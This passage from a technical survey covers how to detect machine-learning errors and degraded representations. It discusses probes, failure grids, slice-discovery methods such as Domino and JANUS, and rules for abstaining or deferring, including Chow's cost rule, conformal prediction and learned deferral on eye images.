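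The same probe was close to chance at predicting which of the corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues suggest that its score may be high for every corrupted problem, whether or not the model recovers from the error. A system could use such a probe to decide when to recheck an earlier step, but the score would not help a user judge how far to trust the final answer.

Activations can also contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the last layer picked the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. As in Veikherman and colleagues' experiments, the probe needs a fixed list of possible answers, which open questions don't have.

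An internal signal can be useful even if it is redundant, because it may take less compute or be available sooner. Li and colleagues' baseline needs several answers to each question, while their probe needs the activations from only one. On Llama's multiple-choice answers, the probe alone did better than the whole baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* describes a probe that gives its estimate before the model writes anything, so a system could send a question elsewhere without generating an answer first.

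An operator could test whether a probe helps in a particular system by comparing two lists of answers, each as long as people have time to check. The first would contain the answers most likely to be wrong according to a score that combines confidence and entropy and is fitted to past errors. The second would use the same signals plus the probe. The probe helps if the second list contains more errors, especially errors the model stated with high confidence. The test has to use the system's own model and the kind of inputs it receives, because results differed so much among Pythia, Llama and the two audio detectors.

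## Drawing the map

A monitor scores one input at a time, but a developer deciding where to use a system needs to know which kinds of input it handles badly. There are two ways to find these kinds of input. The developer can vary factors that already look suspicious, such as object size, and test the model at each setting. Or a program can search a large collection of inputs for groups with unusually many errors, even if nobody knows beforehand what the inputs in a group have in common.

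### Varying known factors

Varying two factors together produces a grid. The axes could be object size and clutter for photos, context length and the position of the evidence for documents, and format and language for text files. The printed-code test used such a grid, with text size and canvas size as its axes.

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model can tell red cars from blue ones in a parking lot. A program renders each car at ten sizes, from 4 to 90 pixels wide, and at eight levels of clutter, which makes 80 cells. The same cars and camera angles appear in every cell, so that only size and clutter differ. In each cell, the developer records accuracy, output confidence and separability, measured as the AUROC of a probe that predicts the colour from the visual tokens. As in the tests with altered statements, each cell needs its own probe. The table shows invented results for four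 cells.

| Cell | Accuracy | Separability | Average confidence | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cars, empty lot | 96% | 0.98 | 95% | None |
| Large cars, crowded lot | 70% | 0.97 | 93% | Unused evidence |
| Small cars, empty lot | 60% | 0.66 | 61% | Visible degradation |
| Small cars, crowded lot | 58% | 0.64 | 92% | Silent degradation |

The developer marks the cells where accuracy and separability fall well below their values in the easiest cell but confidence does not. Without the probe, both crowded lots would look like the same problem. But a closer crop is more likely to help with the small cars, and better use of attention is more likely to help with the large ones.

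Two models can fail on the same inputs with different levels of confidence. In the typing-error experiment, Yadav and colleagues found that LLaDA's confidence averaged 0.983 on its 232 errors and 0.986 on its correct answers. A comparison model that writes one token at a time made 274 errors, and only 34% of them had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Part of that contrast comes from the choice of threshold. The second model's confidence averaged 0.887 on errors and 0.901 on correct answers, so it hardly separated the two either. A grid should therefore store the full distribution of confidence values, separately for right and wrong answers, and not only the share above a fixed threshold.

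### What a grid costs

To estimate a cell's accuracy p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

independent inputs. The worst case is p = 0.5, where a margin of 5 percentage points takes 384 inputs. For 80 cells that is about 31,000. A margin of 10 points takes 96 inputs a cell, or about 7,700 in all. Even then, about four of the 80 estimates will be off by more than the margin.

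Separability is harder to estimate. With 96 inputs, half of each colour, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 9 points, and training the probe requires additional inputs. If a program renders the scenes, it can also output the colour labels, which takes only computing time. With real photos, someone has to find and label enough cars for every cell, and it may be hard to find enough examples of rare combinations.

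Matching the inputs makes comparisons between cells more precise. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% between two cells with 384 inputs each. If the cells contain unrelated cars, the margin of error on the 10-point drop is 5 points. If they contain the same cars, with 12% failing only in the harder cell and 2% only in the easier one, the margin is 3.6 points.

Fitting a curve saves much more, because neighbouring cells then inform each other. A common choice for accuracy at object size s is

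accuracy(s) = g + (1 − g − λ) / (1 + (s₅₀/s)^β)

Here g is the accuracy of guessing, λ is the error rate that remains for very large objects, s₅₀ is the size at which accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values, and β is the steepness of the curve. In a code-reading test, g and λ are close to zero. If β is 4, the model reads 80% of codes at 1.4 times s₅₀ and 94% at twice s₅₀. With 20 inputs at each of ten sizes, the fitted s₅₀ has a margin of error of about 14%. Repeating the test at eight levels of clutter would take 1,600 inputs.

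The developer can fit the same kind of curve to confidence and separability. If accuracy and separability drop at around 12 pixels but confidence doesn't drop until around 6, objects between those sizes are the ones to worry about. But fitting a curve only saves work if the curve has the right shape. Some OpenAI models found fewer symbols in very large drawings than in shrunken copies, which a steadily rising curve can't fit.

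### Choosing the next input

An evenly filled grid wastes many inputs. The model almost always succeeds on codes far larger than s₅₀ and almost always fails on far smaller ones, so those results barely help to locate s₅₀. In the example above, an input at s₅₀ provides about 3.5 times as much information about s₅₀ as the average input. An adaptive test starts with a few inputs at each level, fits a rough curve and places the next inputs where the curve is least certain. In the ideal case, about 460 inputs would locate the eight thresholds as precisely as 1,600 spread evenly.

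Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, used adaptive sampling on a much larger grid. They tested image generators on 758 things, such as "dog", each combined with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "jumping". That gives about 7.36 million possible prompts. If a generator failed on a simple prompt, they skipped every longer prompt that contained it. They also trained a small network to predict success from the words in a prompt, updated it every 10,000 prompts, and first tried the prompts with the lowest predicted chance of success.

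For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tried 439,467 prompts and classed 247,430 as failures. Of the prompts with two attributes, 44% failed, so finding 10,000 failures by trying these prompts in random order would take about 22,700 attempts. With the predictor, it took about 12,500.

The search still needed about 11 million images, and many of the cells are uncertain. A prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the checks on its 25 images succeeded, but with so few images the success rate has a margin of error of about 16 points. The checks came from a vision-language model that agreed with people on only about 85% of attributes, so even a perfect generator might score only slightly above the pass mark. Skipping prompts assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues give the counterexample of "a red strawberry", which can be easier to draw than "a strawberry",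 but they consider such cases rare.

### Searching for unknown factors

A grid can only reveal the effects of factors that someone chose to vary. Slice discovery starts from a labelled dataset and looks for coherent groups of inputs on which the model does badly. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the model's own final-layer representations. Each input i has a representation x_i and a loss ℓ_i. A spotlight with centre μ gives it the weight

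k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

so inputs near the centre count most and distant ones not at all. The search adjusts μ and the width, set by τ, to maximise the weighted average loss

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i

while the weights have to add up to a minimum, such as 2% of the dataset. Without that minimum, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst input. It starts wide enough to cover everything and narrows gradually. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the inputs it has already covered and starts again.

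On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English sentences consistently classified as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because almost all of those were mislabeled, such as a furious complaint with a four-star rating.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, made two changes. They took the vectors from an outside encoder such as CLIP, and they grouped inputs by the type of error as well as by similarity. Their method models each slice S_j as a bell-shaped cloud of vectors z with its own mix of true labels y and predicted labels ŷ. The fit of an input to a slice is

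P(S_j) · P(z | S_j) · P(y | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ | S_j)^γ

where a larger γ gives more weight to the pattern of errors. Because CLIP also turns text into vectors, the method can then describe a slice. It subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the average vector of the slice, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the difference.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photos, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a cue that usually accompanied the right answer, and some had unreliable labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photos, its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

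### Concepts, single objects and language

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a type of classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Their method works in three steps:

1. It changes each predicted concept in turn and keeps those that most affect the answer on misclassified inputs.
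2. It clusters the misclassified inputs by their scores on these concepts.
3. It describes each cluster by the concepts that do most to determine which inputs belong to it.

The usual measure is precision at 10, which is the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice it best matches. The table shows results for one version of the classifier.

| Dataset | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
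|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two handwritten digits) | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage here because its concept labels included the factors behind the weak slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. It cannot work without such labels. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. For example, Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds in another team's tests, described below.

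The concept predictions also help to tell degraded representations from errors in using good ones, which a plain list of errors would not do. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the classifier consistently read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues suspect that some ways of writing a 3 overlap with 2 in the learned representation, which would be a case of merging. In another slice, the classifier recognised both digits as 1 but still added them wrongly, because it had seen few such pairs without the red colouring that usually came with them.

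Whole images are too large a unit for studying the objects that a driving system misses, so *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for slices made up of individual objects. Language models propose possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the description if errors become more likely as the score rises.

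Three experts defined 42 known slices for the benchmark, half for object detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For detection, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for *HiBug2* (2025), which tags inputs and looks for combinations of tags with many errors. On missed objects alone, GH-ESD scored 0.79 and *HiBug2* scored 0.72. The benchmark is easier than real use, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with correct ones for every object outside the known slices.

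"Very distant cars" failed the check because errors did not consistently rise or fall with the score. "Cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to judge. Distance and occlusion both clearly reduced recall in the driving data discussed earlier, so the model may still handle objects poorly when their description is rejected.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied how many human labels it takes to recognise the members of a slice. A small classifier takes Llama 3.1 8B's activations for online comments as input, and a person labels the comments with the least certain predictions. For comments that other readers marked with "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504.

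That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If 80% of comments were outside it, always answering "no" would score 80%. Slices about groups of people, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to trace, but a simple linear classifier barely improved on some slices based on readers' reactions, even with up to 1,000 labels. All the slices came with the dataset, so the experiment measures how many labels it takes to trace a known slice, not the chance of finding a new one.

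### Training a model to find failures

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, do not rely on existing questions. They train one vision-language model to ask another about 1,000 ordinary photos, using reinforcement learning. A third model judges the questions and answers. The reward for a question is

reward = diversity × valid × wrong − penalty

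where "valid" and "wrong" are 1 or 0, diversity is higher for questions unlike earlier ones, and the penalty applies only to invalid questions.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target, the target answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrongly, compared with 32.2% for an untrained questioner and 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. The trained questioner also covered 126 skills, while the others covered at most 109. When Jain and colleagues removed the diversity terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner learned to repeat a few kinds of question that made the target fail.

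These percentages can't be used as error rates on a map because the questioner chose the questions for their difficulty. Human raters also agreed with the automatic judge about failures only 75% of the time. The method is more useful for suggesting the axes of a grid than for estimating the error rate in each cell.

### Patterns that appear by chance

A search that tries many groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors are random. If someone tests 41 unrelated properties at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 88%. Selecting inputs by their errors also exaggerates the error rate. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. A search that returns only the misclassified 10% makes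 it look as if the classifier fails on all such photos.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a check called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties and splits the examples in two. In the first half, it measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels to create decoys, which can differ only by chance. For a threshold τ, the estimated share of false findings is

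(L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys reach the threshold. If 4 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is 5%. Properties that pass must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second half.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions about linked tables, some of which required several lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions with longer lookup chains wrong, compared with 7.5% of those with short chains, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns, although an ordinary slice search had found groups with high error rates.

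Some of the groups may still be real, because the samples were too small to tell. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. JANUS also produced more false findings than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an older correction for multiple tests. With one benchmark's settings and purely random errors, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the older method. The separate second half and some correction for the number of tests are useful, but the decoys seem to add little.

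A real slice can still mislead people. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports that people shown the same slice formed different ideas about what was wrong, and that these ideas were not always correct even when the images formed a coherent group. Slices also overlap. In *HiBug2*, fixing one slice improved results on others that shared some of its tags, so a developer cannot infer the number of separate faults from the number of slices.

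### Factors missing from the data

A search can only find weaknesses on the kinds of input its data includes. If no photo in the collection shows a snow-covered car, no cluster of such cars will appear, and the gap in the map won't mean that the model handles them well. A developer could ask engineers and users to suggest conditions missing from the data, generate some examples and add an axis to the grid.

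The search may also miss a factor that is in the data. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a method similar to Domino on images they had deliberately distorted. They gave each photo of a dog one of five distortions, such as rain or motion blur, at one of four strengths. The distortions cut a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. The method sorted the photos into three clusters that largely followed the type of distortion. Strength did not affect which cluster a photo was put in, so a developer could not use these clusters to find out how much blur is too much, but could use a grid.

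The same method was less useful on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos. The clusters mostly matched the source videos, which could already be identified from the file names. Accuracy was only 44% in one cluster, where nearly all the images came from a poor-quality video. The automatic description of that cluster listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", but not video quality.

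### Clustering inputs that have already merged

In the car classifier, the blue cars that have merged with red ones at (3, 0) have a loss of 6, while the red cars have a loss close to zero. If one car in ten there is blue, the average loss is about 0.6. A spotlight on the final layer might find this region, but it could not separate the blue cars from the red ones, so most of the cars it returned would be red and correctly classified.

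Eyuboglu and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they clustered photos by the activations of the classifier under test. Precision at 10 was nearly 15 points lower than with vectors from either of two outside encoders. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, probably because it then had to represent the cue.

The neighbours of a misclassified input can make the error look well supported. *NObSP* (2026) describes an embedding based on what each input contributes to a classifier's decision. When the classifier was confidently wrong, the input's neighbours in this embedding consistently supported the wrong class.

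An outside encoder helps only if it keeps the difference that the model lost. A search based on CLIP's summary vectors, for example, would probably miss a slice defined by whether an object is on the left or the right. In the test on military vehicles, Alblas and colleagues used the same CLIP model to classify images and to produce the vectors for clustering, so any difference the classifier had lost was also missing from those vectors. It is safer to run the search with two unrelated encoders and to include simple facts that need no encoder, such as object size or text length.

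### How long a map stays valid

Jain and colleagues trained their questioner against three models in turn. The table shows how often each model failed on valid questions overall and on questions that involved two of the skills.

| Target model | All questions | Spotting fine differences | Recognising signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 44.4% | 49.2% |
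| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 12.2% | 49.9% |

A map of the smallest model would have been badly out of date for the newest one on fine differences, but still roughly right on signs. Nobody could have told from the first map alone which parts would still apply. The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because the questioner learned different questions for each target, and a larger questioner found more failures in all three targets.

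A grid is easier than a search to update for a new model. Its inputs and labels stay valid, so the new model needs only another run and new probes. However, if the new model handles every size in the old grid, the grid may need to cover different sizes.

### Maps of representation quality

Nearly all these maps plot model errors. No published map seems to combine accuracy, confidence and separability over a grid of factors, although such work could exist under another name. Haller and colleagues came close for text, but their probes covered only one axis, and their results do not show how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

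The nearest equivalent for images is an experiment in *HOLE* (2025), which tracks how photos from ten classes cluster in one layer under four kinds of corruption at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128, and a measure of how well each class held together fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Each cluster still contained mostly one class (purity 0.92 to 0.96), so *HOLE* concludes that classes shatter and do not merge. That conclusion is a little too strong, since very small clusters are pure almost automatically. A probe may also still recognise a shattered class easily, so shattering alone does not show that the layer has lost the information.

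*Readout Representation* (2025) proposes a score for single images, based on recovering the input from the network's features. Averaging this score within each cell would produce a map. Correctly classified images scored higher than misclassified ones, especially in later layers, and pure noise scored zero, but the comparison used only eight images of each kind.

*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) directly maps regions of the embedding space of a language model trained to recognise offensive text. Its method turns a cloud of points into a network of connected clusters. In most regions, the model gave nearly every text the same label, even where human annotators disagreed. The map therefore shows where the model is confident despite ambiguity in the labels, but the representations in those regions may be sound.

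## Using a degradation signal to abstain or defer

A monitor or map is useful in operation only if it changes what the system does with an input. The system can answer, abstain, or defer to a person or another model. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how bad each outcome would be.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a referral costs c, and the answer is wrong with probability p. Answering costs pC on average, so the system should refer the case when pC > c, or

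p > c / C

Chow published this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the model should refer any input with more than a 5% probability of error.

A degradation score affects the decision to defer only by changing p, the estimated probability of error. If an alarm is L times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, it multiplies the odds of an error by L. Suppose answers are referred when their error probability is above 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An answer with an estimated error probability of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, so an alarm should lead to a referral only if L is above 49/19, or about 2.6. For an answer with a 0.2% error probability, L has to be above about 26. Very confident answers therefore need a much more specific alarm. L also has to be estimated from answers of similar confidence, or it will partly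 double-count the information in the confidence score.

The table works this out for 10,000 answers that each have a 2% chance of being wrong. Every alarm catches 60 of the 200 errors, but the alarms differ in how many correct answers they flag.

| Share of right answers flagged | Referrals | Share of referrals that were errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | – | 4,000 |
| 20% | 2,020 | 3% | 4,820 |
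| 10% | 1,040 | 6% | 3,840 |
| 1% | 158 | 38% | 2,958 |

The first alarm finds errors better than chance, but the system works better without it. The absence of an alarm can also be useful. If an answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, and the alarm stays off half as often for wrong answers as for right ones, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 4% and avoids a referral.

A system can also use the rule to handle merging. Suppose one car in ten at (3, 0) is blue. The model's confidence implies an error probability of 0.2% there, so a rule based on raw confidence never refers these cars. If the developer instead estimates the error rate from checked examples, the estimate is 10%, and the system refers every car at that point. Referral costs 1 per car, while accepting the model's answers would cost an average of 2. The system achieves this saving even though the representation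 doesn't distinguish the blue cars from the others.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates of p are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would suit the fake-speech detector AASIST, whose errors on newer recordings were mostly genuine voices that it confidently called fake. A stricter threshold for "fake" verdicts would refer more of these cases.

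### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can put a number on the harm an error does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two alternatives that don't need one. An operator can fix the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the system must answer and make as few errors as possible. Either way, the system should answer the cases with the lowest error probability first, so a score is useful to the extent that it ranks cases by that probability.

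Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
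| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The confidence score ranks the cases well, but an operator who can accept an error rate of only 5% would still have to send about 98% of them to people. Selective risk is also an average, whereas the cost rule applies to each case. With the threshold at 0.6, selective risk is 13.6%, but the model is wrong on about 18% of the cases that score between 0.6 and 0.8.

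The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Suppose a system gets one of five answers wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the selective risk is zero for the first four levels of coverage and 20% when the system answers all five, an average of 4%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the risks are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% as coverage rises from one answer to five, an average of 46%. AURC therefore penalises confident errors heavily.

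Raising the threshold does not always reduce the risk. Doku proves that it always will only if, for every possible threshold, the model is on average no more accurate on cases just below the threshold than on those above it. A developer can check this by sorting labelled cases into confidence bands and comparing the model's accuracy in each.

The condition can fail when the data change after training. Doku predicted film ratings and used the number of earlier ratings for a user or film as the confidence score. For new users, dropping the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For ratings made later than the training data, dropping the least certain tenth reduced it from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035. A user's taste can change even if the model has many of their old ratings. Disagreement among five models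 worked better as a confidence score, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

These differences are small, but the lesson probably also applies to distances from a reference set, which also measure how much similar data the system has seen. These distances can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but not familiar inputs whose correct answers have changed.

### What conformal guarantees assume

Conformal prediction turns a score into a statistical guarantee. The developer takes n labelled cases and measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. For a target error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest of these values, where

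k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 cases and a target of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. For a new input, the system lists every answer whose value is no higher than the cut-off. It can then answer if the list has one entry and defer otherwise.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the n old ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new case's value is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the list contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or its representations are degraded.

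But the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose 95% of the cars in the photos are large and their lists contain the true colour 94% of the time, while the other 5% are tiny and their lists contain it 20% of the time. The overall rate is 90.3%, so the system meets a 90% target while failing on four in five tiny cars. If the drone then flies higher and 30% of the cars are tiny, the overall rate falls to 72%, even though the rate for each kind of car is unchanged. The guarantee also applies to all lists together, so it doesn't limit the error rate among lists with a single entry, which is the rate that matters if the system answers only in those cases.

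A developer can instead test selective risk directly. If a person checks 59 cases chosen at random from those the system accepted and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below 5%. Trying several thresholds on the same cases requires a correction for multiple tests. This bound also fails when the inputs shift.

Doku reviews methods that update the calibration as data arrive, which can often restore a guarantee under drift. But recalibration can't fix a score that fails to rank wrong answers above right ones. With such a score, a model can meet a guarantee of few errors only by answering very few inputs.

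### Distance scores against plain confidence

The highest softmax probability has been the standard baseline since *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper warned that the raw probability is misleading on its own, because wrong predictions can also have high probabilities.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested whether newer scores predict errors better. They pointed out that researchers often justify OOD detectors as a way to catch a classifier's errors, but test only whether the detectors recognise images from another source. Such a test credits a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier got wrong.

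Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on six image collections, including tissue slides and wildlife photos, under several kinds of shift. No published alternative beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The table shows the AURC, as a percentage, for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. For the row on unfamiliar subtypes, they trained the classifier to recognize broader groups of these classes and left one class from each group out of the training data. For new classes, they excluded the familiar images that the classifier got wrong from the evaluation.

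| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Familiar classes, unfamiliar subtypes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8 | 21.9 |

Distance scores did better than softmax mainly on images that belonged to none of the classifier's classes, where any answer would be wrong. Softmax was better on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions.

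Some of the softmax baseline's apparent weakness comes from rounding. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident answers all tie. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected the vision transformer's errors with an AUROC of 0.859 in 32-bit precision and 0.949 in 64-bit. Computing softmax confidence in 64-bit precision is worth doing before building a monitor to replace it.

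Later work mostly agrees. *VOLTA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that many scores that beat softmax at detecting unfamiliar inputs do worse than it at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing both abilities together, since a deployed system receives both kinds of input at once.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for the part of a representation that adds something to confidence. Their detector, CANARY, discards the 512 directions in which familiar representations vary most and keeps the residual. It then measures the distance from that residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Finally, it converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

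S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w comes from familiar validation images. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over 77 kinds of shifted images.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

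The distances alone were worse than confidence on all three networks. They mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which confidence already shows. Directions that the classifier hardly uses can hold extra information, such as the vertical axis for the displaced car at (3, 8).

CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests and fell only slightly short in the other three. But its gains were also small, at most 0.009 in the table, and were largest where confidence was weakest. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an input that looks typical of the wrong class, as the merged blue car does. I think it makes sense for an operator to start with a well-calibrated confidence score and add distance only if it helps detect the system's own errors.

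### Three places to make the decision

The simplest design applies a threshold to a score after the model has run. It needs few labelled examples, and an operator can move the threshold without retraining.

A second design trains the system to decide. In learned deferral, the classifier gets an extra option, "defer", and a loss function that rewards using it when a wrong answer is likely. One such loss for an example with true class y is

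−log q_y − β log q_defer

where the q's are softmax probabilities over the classes and "defer", and β sets how attractive deferring is. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, q_defer settles at β / (1 + β), and each class's q at its true probability divided by 1 + β. The network then defers whenever the most likely class has a true probability below β. With β = 0.95, this is the cost rule with a 5% threshold. In theory, then, the learned rule and a threshold on perfect probabilities agree, and any difference in practice comes from what the network learns from limited data.

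The third design looks up the input in a map of error rates and decides what to do with it before the model runs. In the invented grid from the previous section, the model gets 42% of small cars in crowded lots wrong, so the system could crop such photos or send them to a person. This avoids a wasted model call and can catch losses that don't show up in the activations. But the system has to know which cell an input belongs to. It can read a document's length or an image's size from the file, but it often can't tell how big a car is until something has located it.

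A map also treats every input in a cell alike, and it needs many labels. Showing that a cell's error rate is below 5% when it is actually 3% takes about 280 labeled inputs. It may be better to use the map as a starting estimate for p, which a monitor then adjusts for each input. If an alarm triples the odds of an error, p rises from 4% to 11% in one cell and from 0.5% to 1.5% in another, and only the first is high enough to justify a referral.

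### Learned deferral on eye images

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (August 2025), Wundram and Baumgartner compared uncertainty thresholds with learned rules for deciding when to defer. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They kept 10% of the images for testing and made copies with five levels of blur and five of noise.

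Wundram and Baumgartner compared seven deferral methods that used the same network architecture. Two learned when to defer, and the other five put a threshold on an uncertainty score, which came from the softmax output or from variation among ten predictions. SWAG, for example, gets its ten predictions by drawing slightly different sets of weights from a distribution fitted during training, while MC Dropout switches off random units for each prediction. Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images each system did not defer. If a system defers well, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more images.

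With clean images, both learned methods improved as they deferred more images, then got worse, one from about 15% deferral and the other from about 40%. Small changes in the deferral setting also caused large changes in how many images they deferred. One method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On noisy images, this method did worse at every deferral rate than without deferral, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly.

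SWAG gave the best results on corrupted images, and on clean ones its accuracy rose as it deferred more. But MC Dropout got worse as it deferred more, even on clean images, and under noise only SWAG and a Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The uncertainty scores clustered near zero, so a tiny change in the threshold could make a system defer everything. The Bayesian network's scores were so small that tuning its threshold would mean adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place, which would be hard in a clinic.

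This evidence covers only one dataset and two learned methods, so it isn't conclusive. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports a learned rule that performed robustly across several datasets and corruptions. Still, a rule trained to predict errors can easily learn which errors were common in its training data. In Doku's film experiment, the AUROC of a classifier trained to spot large errors fell from 0.71 on its training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 after a shift.

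Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera absent from the training data. Every model classified them so badly that comparing deferral rules was pointless. An operator who changes cameras should therefore check accuracy on a labelled sample before relying on any of these rules.

A distance check can trigger deferral on unfamiliar inputs even when the estimated error probability is low. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) raises that estimate to at least 50% if an input's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of 95% of the training data. With a perfect reviewer, the system then refers the case whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review. The paper calls this "a conditional fail-safe, not a robustness guarantee", because it misses shifts that don't change the distance. It also refers some familiar cases unnecessarily.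 About 5% of them exceed the limit by design, and if only 2% of those answers are wrong and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, each referral costs 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4.

### Models that detect missing evidence and answer anyway

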